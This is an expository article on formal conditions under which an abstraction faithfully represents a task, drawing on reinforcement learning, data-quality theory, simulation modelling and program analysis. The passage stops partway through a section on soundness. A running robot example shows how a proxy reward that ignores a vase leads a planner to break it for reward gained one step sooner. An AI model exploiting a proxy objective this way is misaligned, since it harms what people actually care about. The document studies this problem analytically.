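# Formal criteria for when an abstraction faithfully represents a task

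## The basic notions: a task, a simpler description and the map between them

An abstraction is a simpler description that people use in place of a detailed system. A street map can replace a city, and a few quantities such as temperature and volume can replace the molecules of a gas. People plan a route on the map, or predict a pressure from the quantities, and expect the result to hold for the real thing. Programmers expect the same when they check a simplified model of a program for errors, as do engineers when they train a robot in a simplified simulation. Several fields have worked out exact conditions under which such results hold for the detailed system: program analysis, the theory of modelling and simulation, the study of causal models, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards.

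The conditions also matter when people set objectives for machines. An objective, whether written by a person or learned from data by a program, is a function of some description of the task. If the description cannot represent something people care about, the objective cannot depend on it. The objective may also assign scores to combinations of values that the description allows but that never occur.

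Giunchiglia and Walsh (1992), in *A theory of abstraction*, informally describe abstraction as mapping one representation of a problem onto another that preserves certain desirable properties and is simpler to handle because it omits some of the details. Their formal theory does not require this simplicity, and neither do criteria of faithfulness. These criteria concern what the mapping preserves, so a description can satisfy them without being easier to work with.

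### States, maps and cells

The detailed task is called the *concrete system*, and the simpler description is called the *abstract system*. Each has a set of states, $C$ for the concrete system and $X$ for the abstract one. The *abstraction map* is a function $\alpha : C \to X$ that sends each concrete state to its abstract state. The *cell* of an abstract state $x$ is the set of concrete states that $\alpha$ maps to it, $\{c \in C : \alpha(c) = x\}$. Every concrete state lies in exactly one cell. Work on reinforcement learning, such as *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020), usually calls a concrete state a "ground state" and the map a "state abstraction".

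A task is "concrete" only relative to a simpler description of it. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody has access to the raw states of an environment, so even the most detailed formal task depends on a choice of representation. A proof of faithfulness therefore relates two descriptions, and whether the more detailed one is right about the world must be tested empirically.

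A small delivery task makes the definitions definite. A robot has to bring a parcel from a shelf to a loading dock, and there is a vase in the way. The parcel is on the shelf, on the robot or at the dock, and the vase is intact or broken, which makes six concrete states. Three actions are available:

- "careful" moves the parcel one stage, from shelf to robot or from robot to dock;
- "fast" takes the parcel from shelf to dock in one step and breaks the vase;
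- "wait" changes nothing.

The action "careful" also changes nothing once the parcel is at the dock, "fast" changes nothing unless the parcel is on the shelf, and a broken vase stays broken.

A state of the abstract system is a pair $(s, d)$, the outputs of two tag readers. The first gives $s = 1$ if it picks up the parcel's tag at the shelf, the second gives $d = 1$ if it picks up the tag at the dock, and each gives 0 otherwise. The *true reward* scores a state by the objective people actually have, and the *proxy reward* scores it by the one they wrote down in its place. The proxy reward is $0.5s + d$. The true reward is equal to the proxy if the vase is intact and 2 lower if it is broken.

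| Parcel | Vase | Abstract state $(s, d)$ | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| shelf | intact | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| shelf | broken | (1, 0) | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| robot | intact | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| robot | broken | (0, 0) | 0 | −2 |
| dock | intact | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| dock | broken | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |

So three cells contain two concrete states each. The fourth, for the pair of readings (1, 1), is empty because the parcel is never in two places.

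### Which questions an abstract state can settle

A *query* is a question someone asks of the abstract system in the hope that the answer is also true of the concrete one. Formally, it is a function $q$ from concrete states to answers. "Is the parcel at the dock?" is a query with two possible answers, and "What is the true reward?" is a query whose answers are numbers. A question about the future is also a query, because the present state and a fixed plan of action determine the answer, or its probability if chance plays a part.

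One test decides which queries the abstract system can handle. There is a function $\hat q$ on abstract states with $q(c) = \hat q(\alpha(c))$ for every concrete state $c$ if and only if $q$ is constant on every cell. The proof takes two lines:

1. If such a $\hat q$ exists and $\alpha(c) = \alpha(c')$, then $q(c) = \hat q(\alpha(c)) = \hat q(\alpha(c')) = q(c')$.
2. If $q$ is constant on every cell, let $\hat q(x)$ be the common answer on the cell of $x$, and let it be anything at all where the cell is empty.

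The question "Is the parcel at the dock?" passes because the answer is the same for both states in each cell. "Is the vase intact?" fails in all three cells. The true reward also fails, because the cell of (0, 1) contains one state worth 1 and another worth −1. More computing power would not fix these failures. $\hat q$ may be any function, so a neural network of unlimited size that received only $s$ and $d$ would do no better than a lookup table with four entries.

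The test depends on what counts as the abstract state. Suppose the vase starts intact. A jump from (1, 0) straight to (0, 1) can only come from "fast", so anyone who keeps a log of the readings can infer that the vase is broken, although they couldn't from any single reading. This isn't a counterexample to the test, because a description with an extra bit for "the readings have jumped" is a different abstract system with smaller cells, and one has to test it separately.

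Averaging over a cell can answer a failed query for some population of states, but the answer may be badly wrong for the state the robot is in. Reinforcement learning researchers often define the reward of an abstract state as a weighted average over its cell. In the parcel task, if the intact state gets weight $w$ in the cell of (0, 1), the average true reward there is $w \cdot 1 + (1 - w) \cdot (-1) = 2w - 1$, which can be anything from −1 to 1 depending on $w$. The natural weights are the frequencies with which the concrete states occur, and those change with behaviour, so a robot that always uses "careful" and one that always uses "fast" need different values of $w$. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) avoids the problem with an assumption under which all the concrete states in a cell have the same reward for a given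 action, so the weights don't affect the average.

### Faithful to which queries?

An abstraction is *faithful* to a class of queries if it gives the right answer to each of them. The definition has to specify the class because an abstraction faithful to all queries would merge no states. One possible query is "Which concrete state is this?", and its answer is constant on each cell only if every cell has a single member. A map that sends every concrete state to a single point is still faithful to queries whose answer is the same for every concrete state.

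In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), Marvin Minsky defined an object as a model of another, for a given observer, to the extent that the observer can use it to answer questions of interest about the other. Minsky called the relation "inherently ternary" and warned that leaving out the observer's purposes leads to circular definitions or to vague talk of "essential features". Zeigler's *Components of a Theory of Modeling and Simulation* represents these purposes with an experimental frame, which specifies the inputs, the outputs of interest and the context of use. A numerical approximation may be fine in one frame and cause unacceptable error in another, so on Zeigler's account a model is valid only with respect to a frame.

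John Wentworth's essay *What is Abstraction?* uses a street map of New York as an example. The map omits potholes, building facades and street widths, but it can still be used to reliably work out distances and which places can be reached from where. Wentworth also notes that if the class of queries is whatever the map happens to get right, then anything is a map of anything. The later essay *public static what is abstraction* repeats the point and calls choosing queries this way a kind of cheating. The definition has content only if the queries are chosen independently of the map, in practice based on what people need to know about the task.

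### The commuting condition

So far nothing has moved. Suppose the concrete system takes a step under action $a$, from $c$ to $T_a(c)$, and the abstract system has its own step for the same action, from $x$ to $U_a(x)$. One can then get from a concrete state to a later abstract state by two routes, along the top and down the right-hand side of a square, or down the left-hand side and along the bottom:

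```
   c    ---- act: T_a ---->    T_a(c)
   |                             |
 abstract: α                 abstract: α
   |                             |
   v                             v
  α(c)  ---- act: U_a ---->   same abstract state
```

The *commuting condition* is that both routes end in the same place, for every concrete state and every action:

$$\alpha(T_a(c)) = U_a(\alpha(c)).$$

If the parcel is on the shelf and the vase is intact, "fast" moves the parcel to the dock and breaks the vase, and the abstraction maps the resulting state to (0, 1). Abstracting first gives (1, 0), which the abstract version of "fast" also sends to (0, 1). The two orders give the same result for all eighteen combinations of the six states and three actions, because how an action moves the parcel never depends on the condition of the vase.

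Squares that close can stand side by side, so a condition on single steps covers plans of any length. If $T$ and $U$ now denote the effect of a whole sequence of actions, then $\alpha(T(c)) = U(\alpha(c))$ still holds. For any query that is constant on cells it follows that

$$q(T(c)) = \hat q(\alpha(T(c))) = \hat q(U(\alpha(c))),$$

which means that running the abstract system forward and reading off the answer is as good as running the concrete one. Zeigler, Praehofer and Kim (2000), in *Introduction to Systems Modeling Concepts*, call a correspondence of this kind a *homomorphism*, and in its strict form they require corresponding states to produce the same outputs as well as to make corresponding transitions. They also allow a looser form in which one system takes several small steps to match one large step of the other, as two uses of "careful" would match a single abstract action "deliver".

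The parcel task fully satisfies the commuting condition, although the abstract system contains nothing about the vase. The problem is that the true reward, a query people care about, isn't constant on the cells, and checking the transitions alone won't reveal this.

The commuting condition can fail. If we remove the shelf reader, the abstract state is just $d$, and shelf and robot share the cell $d = 0$. "Careful" takes the parcel from the robot to the dock, where $d = 1$, but from the shelf only to the robot, where $d$ is still 0, so no choice of $U_{\text{careful}}(0)$ is right in both cases. This is the constant-on-cells test applied to the query "Which abstract state comes next?" For a given map, an abstract step that closes the square exists exactly when the answer to that query is constant on every cell. Vereecken and colleagues work through a similar case with five states, two of which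 share a cell. The outcome of an action taken from the merged state depends on which action came before it, and so does the reward, which is 0 after one history and 1 after the other. They conclude that no abstract decision process on those states is faithful to the original.

A more detailed map can fail the commuting condition where a coarser one satisfies it. This cannot happen with a fixed query, because splitting a cell cannot make a constant answer vary. Abel describes a wide hallway, drawn as a grid, with the exit at the far end. A map that keeps only the distance along the hallway merges each row of the grid into one abstract state. A step forward from any square in a row leads to the next row, so the condition holds. Abel also draws a version that merges only one row and keeps all the other squares separate. This map keeps far more detail, so the abstract system has more to predict.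 A step forward from the merged row may now lead to any of several abstract states, so no transition rule on the abstract states can track every path.

### Markov decision processes and discounting

Reinforcement learning adds chance and reward to this picture. A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $T(c' \mid c, a)$ of arriving in state $c'$ after taking action $a$ in state $c$, and a reward for each such transition. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not affect these probabilities or rewards. The commuting condition then requires that, for each action, all the states in a cell have the same total probability of landing in any given cell.

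A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. Its quality depends on the rewards it collects over time, and the usual way of adding them up is the discounted sum, or *return*,

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where $R_1$ is the reward of the first step and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. The first reward counts in full and later ones count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the process never ends, and it also expresses a preference for reward sooner over reward later. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

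The parcel task is a Markov decision process in which every probability is 0 or 1. Each step earns the reward of the state it leads to, so the starting state adds no reward. From the shelf with the vase intact, "fast" earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of −1 on its first step.

A policy that takes the abstract state as its input passes the constant-on-cells test by construction. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines its class of policies as those that behave the same in all concrete states with the same abstract state. A robot with such a policy does the same thing whether the vase is whole or in pieces. If the squares close and the reward is constant on cells, the return of any such policy is also constant on cells, because each term of the sum is. The abstract system therefore gives exact returns for the proxy reward, but it cannot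 do so for the true reward.

### "Sound" and "complete"

Many authors state their criteria with the words "sound" and "complete", whose meanings vary between fields. In program analysis, a sound method is usually one that overlooks no behaviour the program can have, even if it raises false alarms. In logic, a set of inference rules is sound if it proves only valid formulas and complete if it proves all of them, while a theory is complete if it settles every question that its language can express. Giunchiglia and Walsh use "complete" in both of these senses, but neither describes the relation between a concrete system and an abstract one. For that relation they use separate terms, depending on whether the abstract system has more theorems, fewer or the same ones.

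## Missing, merged and meaningless states

A company keeps records so that its staff can learn about customers, stock and payments without going to look. The records are useful only if someone can work back from them to the facts. Wand and Wang (1994) built a definition of data quality on this idea in *Anchoring Data Quality Dimensions in Ontological Foundations*, which appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 1996. They were responding to a literature that listed many desirable qualities of data, such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness, but did not agree on what they meant. Wand and Wang worked out the ways in which a mapping between two sets of states can go wrong. They define a *data deficiency* as a mismatch between the view of the world that people would infer from an information system and the view they would get by observing the world directly.

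### Proper representation and its failures

In Wand and Wang's account, the real-world system is the concrete system and the information system is the abstract one. A system's state is the values of its attributes at a given time. Laws rule out some combinations of values, and the remaining combinations form the *lawful state space*. In a database, the laws are the rules the designer has imposed, such as a rule that a delivery date cannot come before the order date. Wand and Wang write $RW_L$ for the lawful states of the real-world system and $IS_L$ for those of the information system.

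Two mappings connect the spaces. The representation mapping, $Rep : RW_L \to IS_L$, covers building the system and filling it with data. The interpretation mapping, $Int : IS_L \to RW_L$, covers reading the data and inferring a state of the world. The information system *properly represents* the real-world system if two conditions hold:

1. every lawful state of the real-world system has at least one state in the information system;
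2. no two lawful states of the real-world system share a state in the information system.

Together, the conditions guarantee that a user who reads the correct code can recover the real state. One real state can still have several codes, as when a database accepts both "Street" and "St." in the same address. Wand and Wang do not count this as a design fault because they consider any resulting confusion a cognitive matter outside the designer's control. The parcel task's abstraction map $\alpha$ is a special case because it gives each concrete state exactly one abstract state.

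Wand and Wang derive four defects from this definition:

- *Incomplete representation*: some lawful state of the real world has no code. Their example is a customer database that cannot hold an address outside the United States.
- *Ambiguous representation*: two or more real states share a code. A database may have room for one phone number and no way to show whether it belongs to the home or the office. A field with too few digits has the same fault, although people usually call that a lack of precision.
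- *Meaningless states*: the information system has a lawful state to which no real state corresponds.
- *Garbling*: a person or device records the wrong state while the system is in use. If the recorded state is meaningless, the user cannot interpret it. If it is meaningful, the user infers something false.

Only incompleteness and ambiguity violate the two conditions. An information system with meaningless states can still be a proper representation, although $Int$ is undefined on part of $IS_L$. Wand and Wang still call this poor design because it allows meaningless data, though such data appear only after an error in operation.

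The parcel record cannot be incomplete, because the two tag readers always show something and so every concrete state gets a pair of readings $(s, d)$. If the parcel fell on the floor, the readers would show (0, 0), and the new state would join the cell for a parcel on the robot. A map defined on every concrete state therefore merges states that it might otherwise have missed. A record can be incomplete only if the recorder can fail to find a code, as a clerk can when the form has boxes only for "shelf" and "dock". Wand and Wang observe that people without a suitable code can also pick a wrong one, in which case the design fault produces incorrect data.

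All three occupied cells of the record are ambiguous because the record does not show whether the vase is intact. The pair (1, 1) is a meaningless state, yet the proxy reward formula assigns it 1.5, more than any real state. Garbling can produce either a meaningful but wrong record or a meaningless one. If the dock reader misses the tag of a parcel at the dock, the record shows (0, 0), and the user wrongly concludes that the robot is carrying the parcel. If it instead picks up a stray signal while the parcel is on the shelf, the record shows (1, 1), which anyone who knows the task can recognize as an error.

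That last case explains why designers sometimes add meaningless combinations deliberately. If all 10,000 possible four-digit customer numbers are in use, every typing error produces another customer's number. Adding a check digit, calculated from the first four, raises the number of possible strings to 100,000 but leaves only 10,000 valid ones. If a garbled entry were equally likely to be any string, nine in ten would be invalid, and the software could reject them. In Wand and Wang's terms, the check digit enlarges the set of possible states without enlarging the set of lawful ones. An *integrity constraint*, a rule that makes the database refuse certain combinations, excludes the states that are possible but not lawful. A constraint against (1, 1) would do the same for the parcel record.

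### When each part is right and the whole is wrong

Designers usually build a system out of components, each representing one part of the world. Wand and Wang show that the joint state can be deficient even when every component is a proper representation of its own part. They describe an investment firm that trades in several stock markets and has one subsystem for its position in each.

Suppose the firm trades in two markets and only one transaction has reached the records. Both subsystems are then in lawful states, and so is the whole, but the whole describes a position the firm does not hold. In another case, a supervisory mechanism prevents traders from exceeding a maximum exposure. A trader buys in one market and sells in another, and stays within the limit. If the purchase is recorded before the sale, the firm's total exposure temporarily appears to exceed the limit, a state the real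 trading system cannot be in. The subsystems also keep their own copies of exchange rates. If only one copy is updated, users can infer two different values for the same currency.

The tag readers have the same problem. Each reader properly represents whether the parcel is at its location, but their combined record can be wrong even when neither reader malfunctions. Suppose the action "fast" takes the parcel to the dock. If the dock reader updates a second before the shelf reader, the record shows (1, 1) for that second. If the shelf reader updates first, the record shows (0, 0), so the parcel appears to be on the robot, where it never was.

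Meaningless states multiply as components are added. With ten places and one reader at each, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of readings. A single parcel can be at one of the ten places or on the robot, so only 11 combinations correspond to a possible location. The other 1,013 are meaningless, but checking the readers one at a time would not reveal this.

### Ambiguity depends on purpose

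Useful abstractions merge states, so under the definition of proper representation they are ambiguous if $RW_L$ includes the differences they ignore. Whether an abstraction counts as faulty therefore depends on what $RW_L$ contains. The tag readings represent $RW_L$ properly if it contains only the three positions of the parcel, but every reading is ambiguous if it also contains the vase.

Wand and Wang leave this choice outside their theory. They distinguish an external view, which concerns why people need the data and how they use them, from an internal view, which concerns design and operation. They consider only the internal view because they want dimensions of quality that are comparable across applications. They therefore explicitly assume that the requirements given to the designer capture the users' true intentions. Applying the theory can therefore reveal that a database fails to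 record something in the requirements, but not that the requirements are incomplete. For example, the parcel record would pass if nobody had mentioned the vase in the requirements.

The queries of the previous section can restore purpose to the definition. Let $Q$ be the set of queries that users need to answer. Two concrete states count as one real-world state if every query in $Q$ has the same answer in both, and $RW_L$ is the set of resulting groups. No two real-world states then share a code exactly when every query in $Q$ is constant on cells. If the only query is "Is the parcel at the dock?", there are two groups. The group "not at the dock" has two codes, (1, 0) and (0, 0), which the definition permits. Adding "Is the vase intact?" makes four groups. Only three codes are in use, so at least two groups share a code and the representation cannot be proper.

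A related dispute concerns the philosophy behind these definitions. Wand and Wang take their notions of thing, property, state and law from the philosopher Mario Bunge's ontology, a general account of what exists. Yair Wand and Ron Weber had begun to apply it to information systems in 1986, and the result became known as the Bunge-Wand-Weber ontology. Wyssusek (2006), in *On Ontological Foundations of Conceptual Modelling*, complained that nobody had scrutinised its claimed validity in twenty years, and offered a critical review to start a debate. *A Critical Assessment of the Bunge-Wand-Weber Ontology for Conceptual Modeling* objects more specifically that Bunge's ontology describes material objects whose physical properties exist independently of human perception, and leaves out intentions, meanings and things that people create by agreement, such as money, contracts and corporations. Because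 these are central to businesses, the paper concludes that the ontology is an inappropriate foundation for modelling businesses. In the parcel task, for example, two situations could be physically identical and differ only in whether the customer now owns the parcel.

Defenders of the theory can answer from their definition of what an information system represents. In *Information Systems as Representations*, Recker, Indulska, Weber and colleagues describe this as the meaning of real-world phenomena as stakeholders perceive it. Wand and Wang likewise require a mapping only into perceived states, not "real" ones, and treat attributes as characteristics that people assign to things according to purpose and experience. On this reading, ownership can be an attribute like any other. Defenders also appeal to evidence, but it is limited. Recker and colleagues report that their earlier review of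 69 papers on the theory's successes and failures found signs of both, but too little systematic work for a clear verdict.

The four defects still apply despite the objection, because their definitions require only two sets and a relation between them, and a set of states can include who owns what. The objection is stronger against the idea that an ontology of material things could tell a designer which attributes to include. The defenders rely on stakeholders to decide that, so the choice of $RW_L$ again depends on purpose.

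### Experimental frames

Zeigler's experimental frame makes a model's purpose an explicit part of the formalism. Zeigler and Sarjoughian (2002), in *Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V of Large Scale Complex Simulation*, use a forest fire to show how different objectives lead to different frames. Firefighters need a model that starts from all the known fuel, wind and terrain conditions and produces a detailed map of the fire's spread after, say, five hours. People who want to prevent fires need a coarser model of a wider area. They run it under many combinations of lightning, wind, rain and temperature, with firebreaks in different places, and each run may output only a single bit indicating whether the fire engulfed the residential area. They can then rank the firebreaks by how often the residential area was spared.

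A frame has three parts, which *Context, Composition, Automation, and Communication* (2023) describes as a generator that supplies inputs, a transducer that analyses outputs, and an acceptor that decides whether the experimental conditions hold. A frame for the parcel task might have these:

- a generator that issues any sequence of "careful", "fast" and "wait";
- a transducer that counts the steps until the parcel reaches the dock;
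- an acceptor that admits only runs that begin with the parcel on the shelf and the vase intact.

The abstract system built on the tag readings is valid in this frame, since it gives the right number of steps for every sequence.

If we change the transducer to report the condition of the vase, the abstract system has no variable from which to compute the report. Zeigler and Sarjoughian treat this as a failure of *applicability*. In their account, a model must be able to accommodate a frame before anyone can ask whether it is valid there. The distinction is useful because a model that cannot express the answer needs a different repair from one that gives wrong answers.

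If the generator issues only "careful" and "wait", the vase stays intact. The true reward then equals the proxy reward in every state that a run can reach, and the tag readings determine the true reward exactly. Zeigler and Sarjoughian note that it is easier to find a valid model for a more restrictive frame, and here the restriction removes the ambiguity. But this result depends on keeping the restriction in place. A planner that uses the proxy reward and can choose "fast" will do so, because it then reaches the dock and earns the reward one step sooner. That choice takes the planner outside the frame in which the proxy was accurate.

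### Levels of specification

How closely a model must match a system also depends on what people know about the system. Zeigler and colleagues arrange this knowledge in five levels and illustrate them with a forest that receives lightning, rain and wind and gives off smoke.

| Level | What it specifies | In the forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, observation frame | Which inputs and outputs to observe, over what time | Lightning, rain and wind as inputs, smoke as output |
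| 1, input/output behaviour | Recorded pairs of inputs and outputs | The same lightning bolt precedes heavy smoke in one record and a brief fire in another |
| 2, input/output function | The output that follows from each input and initial state | Dry vegetation gives a major fire, moist vegetation a brief one |
| 3, state transition | How inputs change the state | A bolt on wet forest dries it, so a second bolt starts a major fire |
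| 4, coupled components | The parts and their connections | Neighbouring patches of land that affect one another |

The conflicting records at level 1 are a case of ambiguity. The description "lightning struck" covers two different states of the forest, and the initial state at level 2 separates them.

Zeigler and Sarjoughian define three strengths of validity. A model has *replicative* validity if its behaviour agrees with the system's, within an acceptable tolerance, in every experiment that the frame allows. It has *predictive* validity if it can also predict behaviour not yet seen, which requires setting the model to a state that corresponds to the system's state. It has *structural* validity if it also goes through its transitions in the same way as the system, step by step and component by component. Each strength implies the weaker ones, but not the reverse. In a frame that never issues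 "fast", for example, a model in which "fast" does nothing can have replicative validity, although it is wrong about how the task works. They also warn that a very detailed model can be badly wrong because some of its components work differently from the real ones.

### When components can be lumped

The homomorphism of the previous section belongs to level 3. Modellers in this tradition use it to relate a detailed *base model* to a simpler *lumped model*, which often replaces several quantities with their total. Zeigler and Weinberg (1970), in *System Theoretic Analysis of Models*, needed it to simulate a cell of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which contains more than 3,000 kinds of molecule. They combined the molecules into a few chemical pools and asked when the pools would behave as the detailed system does. Their condition is again the commuting condition, $h(\tau(s)) = \tau'(h(s))$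 for every state $s$ of the base model, where $\tau$ is one step of the base model, $\tau'$ is one step of the lumped model and $h$ maps base states to lumped states.

A warehouse with two racks of parcels shows when a total is enough. The base model records the number of parcels on the left rack, $a$, and on the right rack, $b$. The lumped model records only the total, $n = a + b$. Suppose robots remove a tenth of the parcels from each rack every day.

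- From (60, 40), the racks go to (54, 36), a total of 90.
- From (20, 80), they go to (18, 72), also a total of 90.

States with equal totals lead to states with equal totals, so the lumped rule $\tau'(n) = 0.9n$ is exact over any number of days.

Now suppose that the robots remove a tenth from the left rack but half from the right.

- From (60, 40), the racks go to (54, 20), a total of 74.
- From (20, 80), they go to (18, 40), a total of 58.

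Both states have a total of 100, but their totals differ the next day, so no rule that uses only $n$ can be right for both. An exact rule would need a constant $K$ with $0.9a + 0.5b = K(a + b)$ for all $a$ and $b$, and no such constant exists. Zeigler, Koertje and Zanni (2024), in *The utility of homomorphism concepts in simulation*, identify homogeneity as the general principle, meaning that modellers can justify a homomorphism when the components have the same structure and connections. Even with equal rates, the total is not enough in a frame whose output is the number on the left rack, because a homomorphism must also give the right outputs.

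Zeigler and Weinberg faced the same equation with an enzyme, a molecule that speeds up the conversion of one chemical into another. The enzyme comes in three forms, with zero, one or two molecules of the product attached, and each form works at its own rate. If $E_0$, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the concentrations of the forms and $k_0$, $k_1$ and $k_2$ their rate constants, a model that records only the total enzyme needs a combined rate $K$ such that

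$$k_0E_0 + k_1E_1 + k_2E_2 = K(B)\,(E_0 + E_1 + E_2),$$

where $K$ may depend on $B$, the concentration of the product. For arbitrary concentrations this requires the three constants to be equal, which they generally are not. Zeigler and Weinberg rescued the lumping with an assumption that the forms settle into a steady state quickly compared with the reaction itself. In a steady state the proportions of the three forms depend only on $B$, so $K(B)$ is simply the corresponding weighted average of the constants.

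The same fix works for the warehouse. If staff rearrange the parcels every night so that the left rack holds 60 percent of them, 74 percent remain after each day's removals, and $n$ again follows an exact rule. But the rule holds only as long as staff do this every night.

The rearrangement also lets us go back from the total to the racks. Davis and Zeigler, in *Multi-resolution Modeling and Integrated Families of Models*, consider this a tougher kind of consistency than the commuting condition, because aggregation normally discards the information needed to restore the detail. Restoring it can still work when the final detail does not depend on the initial detail. Their example is a group of warships that moves to a new location and takes up positions set by doctrine, regardless of where each ship was before.

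When exact lumping fails, the error may still be acceptable. Zeigler and Weinberg propose measuring it as the largest gap between $h(\tau(s))$ and $\tau'(h(s))$ over the states of interest. With unequal rates and 100 parcels, the next day's total is $50 + 0.4a$, which runs from 50 to 90, so a prediction of 70 is wrong by at most 20. If the frame admits only states with 50 to 70 parcels on the left rack, the total lies between 70 and 78, and a prediction of 74 is wrong by at most 4. Zeigler (2018), in *The role of approximate morphisms in multiresolution modeling*, returned to the problem of relating such departures from strict lumping to the resulting error in a model's behaviour. The one-step error isn't enough to judge longer runs because the split between the racks can change. After one day, 60 parcels on the left and 40 on the right become 54 and 20.

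Davis and Zeigler warn, in the context of military modelling, that an aggregate rule that was right for a typical mix may fail against an opponent who chooses the mix. Physicists can average over molecules because molecules do not respond to the averaging, but commanders try to keep things from averaging out, for instance by concentrating their forces. The warning applies well beyond military modelling. The warehouse rule would fail in the same way if someone who wanted fast removal could decide where new parcels go and put them all on the right rack.

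Checking the homomorphism condition often takes a lot of computation. According to *Challenges of Achieving Efficient Simulations Through Model Abstraction* (2018), it requires simulating both models and showing exhaustively that their states and outputs stay consistent, but the detailed model may be too slow for even a limited set of experiments. Such slowness is a common reason for wanting a lumped model. Zeigler and Sarjoughian, writing about the similar task of verifying a simulation program, regard formal proof as difficult or impossible for large systems, but they point out that testers can still use the homomorphism condition to identify which combinations of inputs and states to cover.

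### Validity frames

An experimental frame specifies an experiment, but engineers also want to know the range of conditions in which a model is safe to use. *Towards an Ontological Framework for Validity Frames* (Mittal, Eslampanah and colleagues, 2023) defines a *validity frame* as a collection of experimental frames in which a model validly represents its system. Validity is always relative to a property of interest, a measure of distance between the measured and simulated values of that property, and a maximum acceptable distance.

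Their example is an electrical resistor, with resistance as the property of interest and 0.1 ohm as the threshold. One model treats the resistance as a constant, $R_0$. The other lets it vary with temperature: $R = R_0(1 + \alpha_R(T - T_0))$, where $\alpha_R$ depends on the material and $T_0$ is a reference temperature. They compared both models with a real resistor at five temperatures. The temperature-dependent model stayed within the threshold at all five, while the constant model failed only at 180 °C. Since the constant model takes less computation, it is the better choice wherever it is valid.

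The five tests do not determine where that is. Mittal and colleagues therefore distinguish the *abstract* validity frame, which contains every condition in which the model is valid and may be infinite, from the *concrete* validity frame, which contains the conditions in which tests have found it valid. They record failures in a concrete *invalidity* frame. An engineer uses the two concrete frames to estimate an *inferred* validity frame. In the example, they infer that a model is valid between any two neighbouring temperatures at which it passed, which gives 31 to 144 °C for the constant model and 31 to 180 °C for the other.

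That inference is reasonable for a resistor, whose resistance changes gradually with temperature. It would be unsafe for the parcel task, where changing a single action can break the vase. If the proxy reward is treated as a model of the true reward and the threshold is an exact match, the abstract validity frame contains every run in which the vase starts intact and the robot never uses "fast" while the parcel is on the shelf. Tests on any number of careful runs would support the proxy, but interpolating between them would not predict the error of 2 that one use of "fast" produces.

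Whether a proxy reward is faithful depends as much on the property of interest as on the conditions. If the vase is already broken at the start, the proxy is wrong by 2 in every state, so it fails any test of its values with a threshold below 2. But the error is the same whatever the robot does, so a user can still rely on the proxy to rank plans of equal length.

Such tests reveal some omitted variables more easily than others. The constant model of the resistor leaves out temperature, which affects resistance. Engineers testing resistance could have noticed that their measurements sometimes differed from the prediction, and then looked for the reason, even if they had never thought of temperature. A broken vase never affects the tag readings, so checking those readings against predictions would not reveal it.

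## Soundness and completeness in program analysis

Each test examines one run, so a program that passes a million tests may still fail on the next input. A static analyser examines a program's text without running it and draws conclusions about all its runs, for example that the program never divides by zero. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do, so analysers must approximate. Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out a general theory of such approximation, *abstract interpretation*, in papers of 1977 and 1979. Their theory relaxes the commuting condition in only one direction, so an abstract system can still give reliable answers where no exact one exists.

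### Sets of states and their descriptions

In abstract interpretation, a *property* is a set of program states. If a program has a single integer variable $x$, a state is an integer. The property "x is positive" is the set of all positive integers, and the property "x is −7 or 7" is the set $\{-7, 7\}$. A program $f$ maps a set $S$ of starting states to the set $f(S)$ of states in which it can finish. If it runs forever from every state in $S$, $f(S)$ is empty.

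An *abstract domain* is a collection of simplified descriptions of sets. The interval domain describes a set of integers by its smallest and largest members. The *abstraction function* $\alpha$ maps each set to its most precise description, and the *concretisation function* $\gamma$ maps each description to the set of all states it allows. For example, $\alpha(\{-7, 7\})$ is the interval $[-7, 7]$, and $\gamma([-7, 7])$ contains all fifteen integers from −7 to 7. Applying $\alpha$ and then $\gamma$ to a set $S$ gives $A(S) = \gamma(\alpha(S))$, which in this example adds thirteen integers to the original set.

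The two functions form a *Galois connection* if, for every set $S$ and every description $a$,

$$\alpha(S) \le a \quad \text{if and only if} \quad S \subseteq \gamma(a),$$

where $\le$ means "at least as precise as". The right-hand side expresses what people want to know, that $a$ is true of every state in $S$. The left-hand side compares two descriptions, which a computer can do even if $S$ is infinite. For $S = \{-7, 7\}$, both sides hold when $a$ is $[-10, 10]$ and both fail when $a$ is $[0, 10]$. It follows that the round trip never loses a state, so $S \subseteq A(S)$, and that a second round trip adds nothing.

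The parcel task fits this pattern. A description is now a set of tag readings, $\alpha(S)$ collects the readings of all the states in $S$, and $\gamma$ maps a set of readings to all the states that produce them. So $\gamma$ always returns whole cells, as it does in the sign domain, which *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) uses as an example. The sign domain divides the integers into negative numbers, zero and positive numbers, and describes a set by the parts it intersects. Intervals are different because they can overlap, so 5 belongs to both $[0, 7]$ and $[3, 9]$.

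Most research on completeness assumes a *Galois insertion*, a Galois connection with $\alpha(\gamma(a)) = a$ for every description $a$. This condition excludes meaningless states. No parcel is ever in two places, so $\gamma(\{(1, 1)\})$ is the empty set, and abstracting the empty set gives an empty set of readings instead of $\{(1, 1)\}$. In a domain built from cells, the equation holds for all descriptions exactly when every cell has a member. A designer can always obtain an insertion by deleting the surplus descriptions, which here are all those that contain $(1, 1)$.

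### An inclusion and an equation

An analyser needs an abstract version of the program, $f^\sharp$, that turns descriptions into descriptions. In program analysis, $f^\sharp$ is *sound* if

$$\alpha(f(S)) \le f^\sharp(\alpha(S)) \quad \text{for every } S.$$

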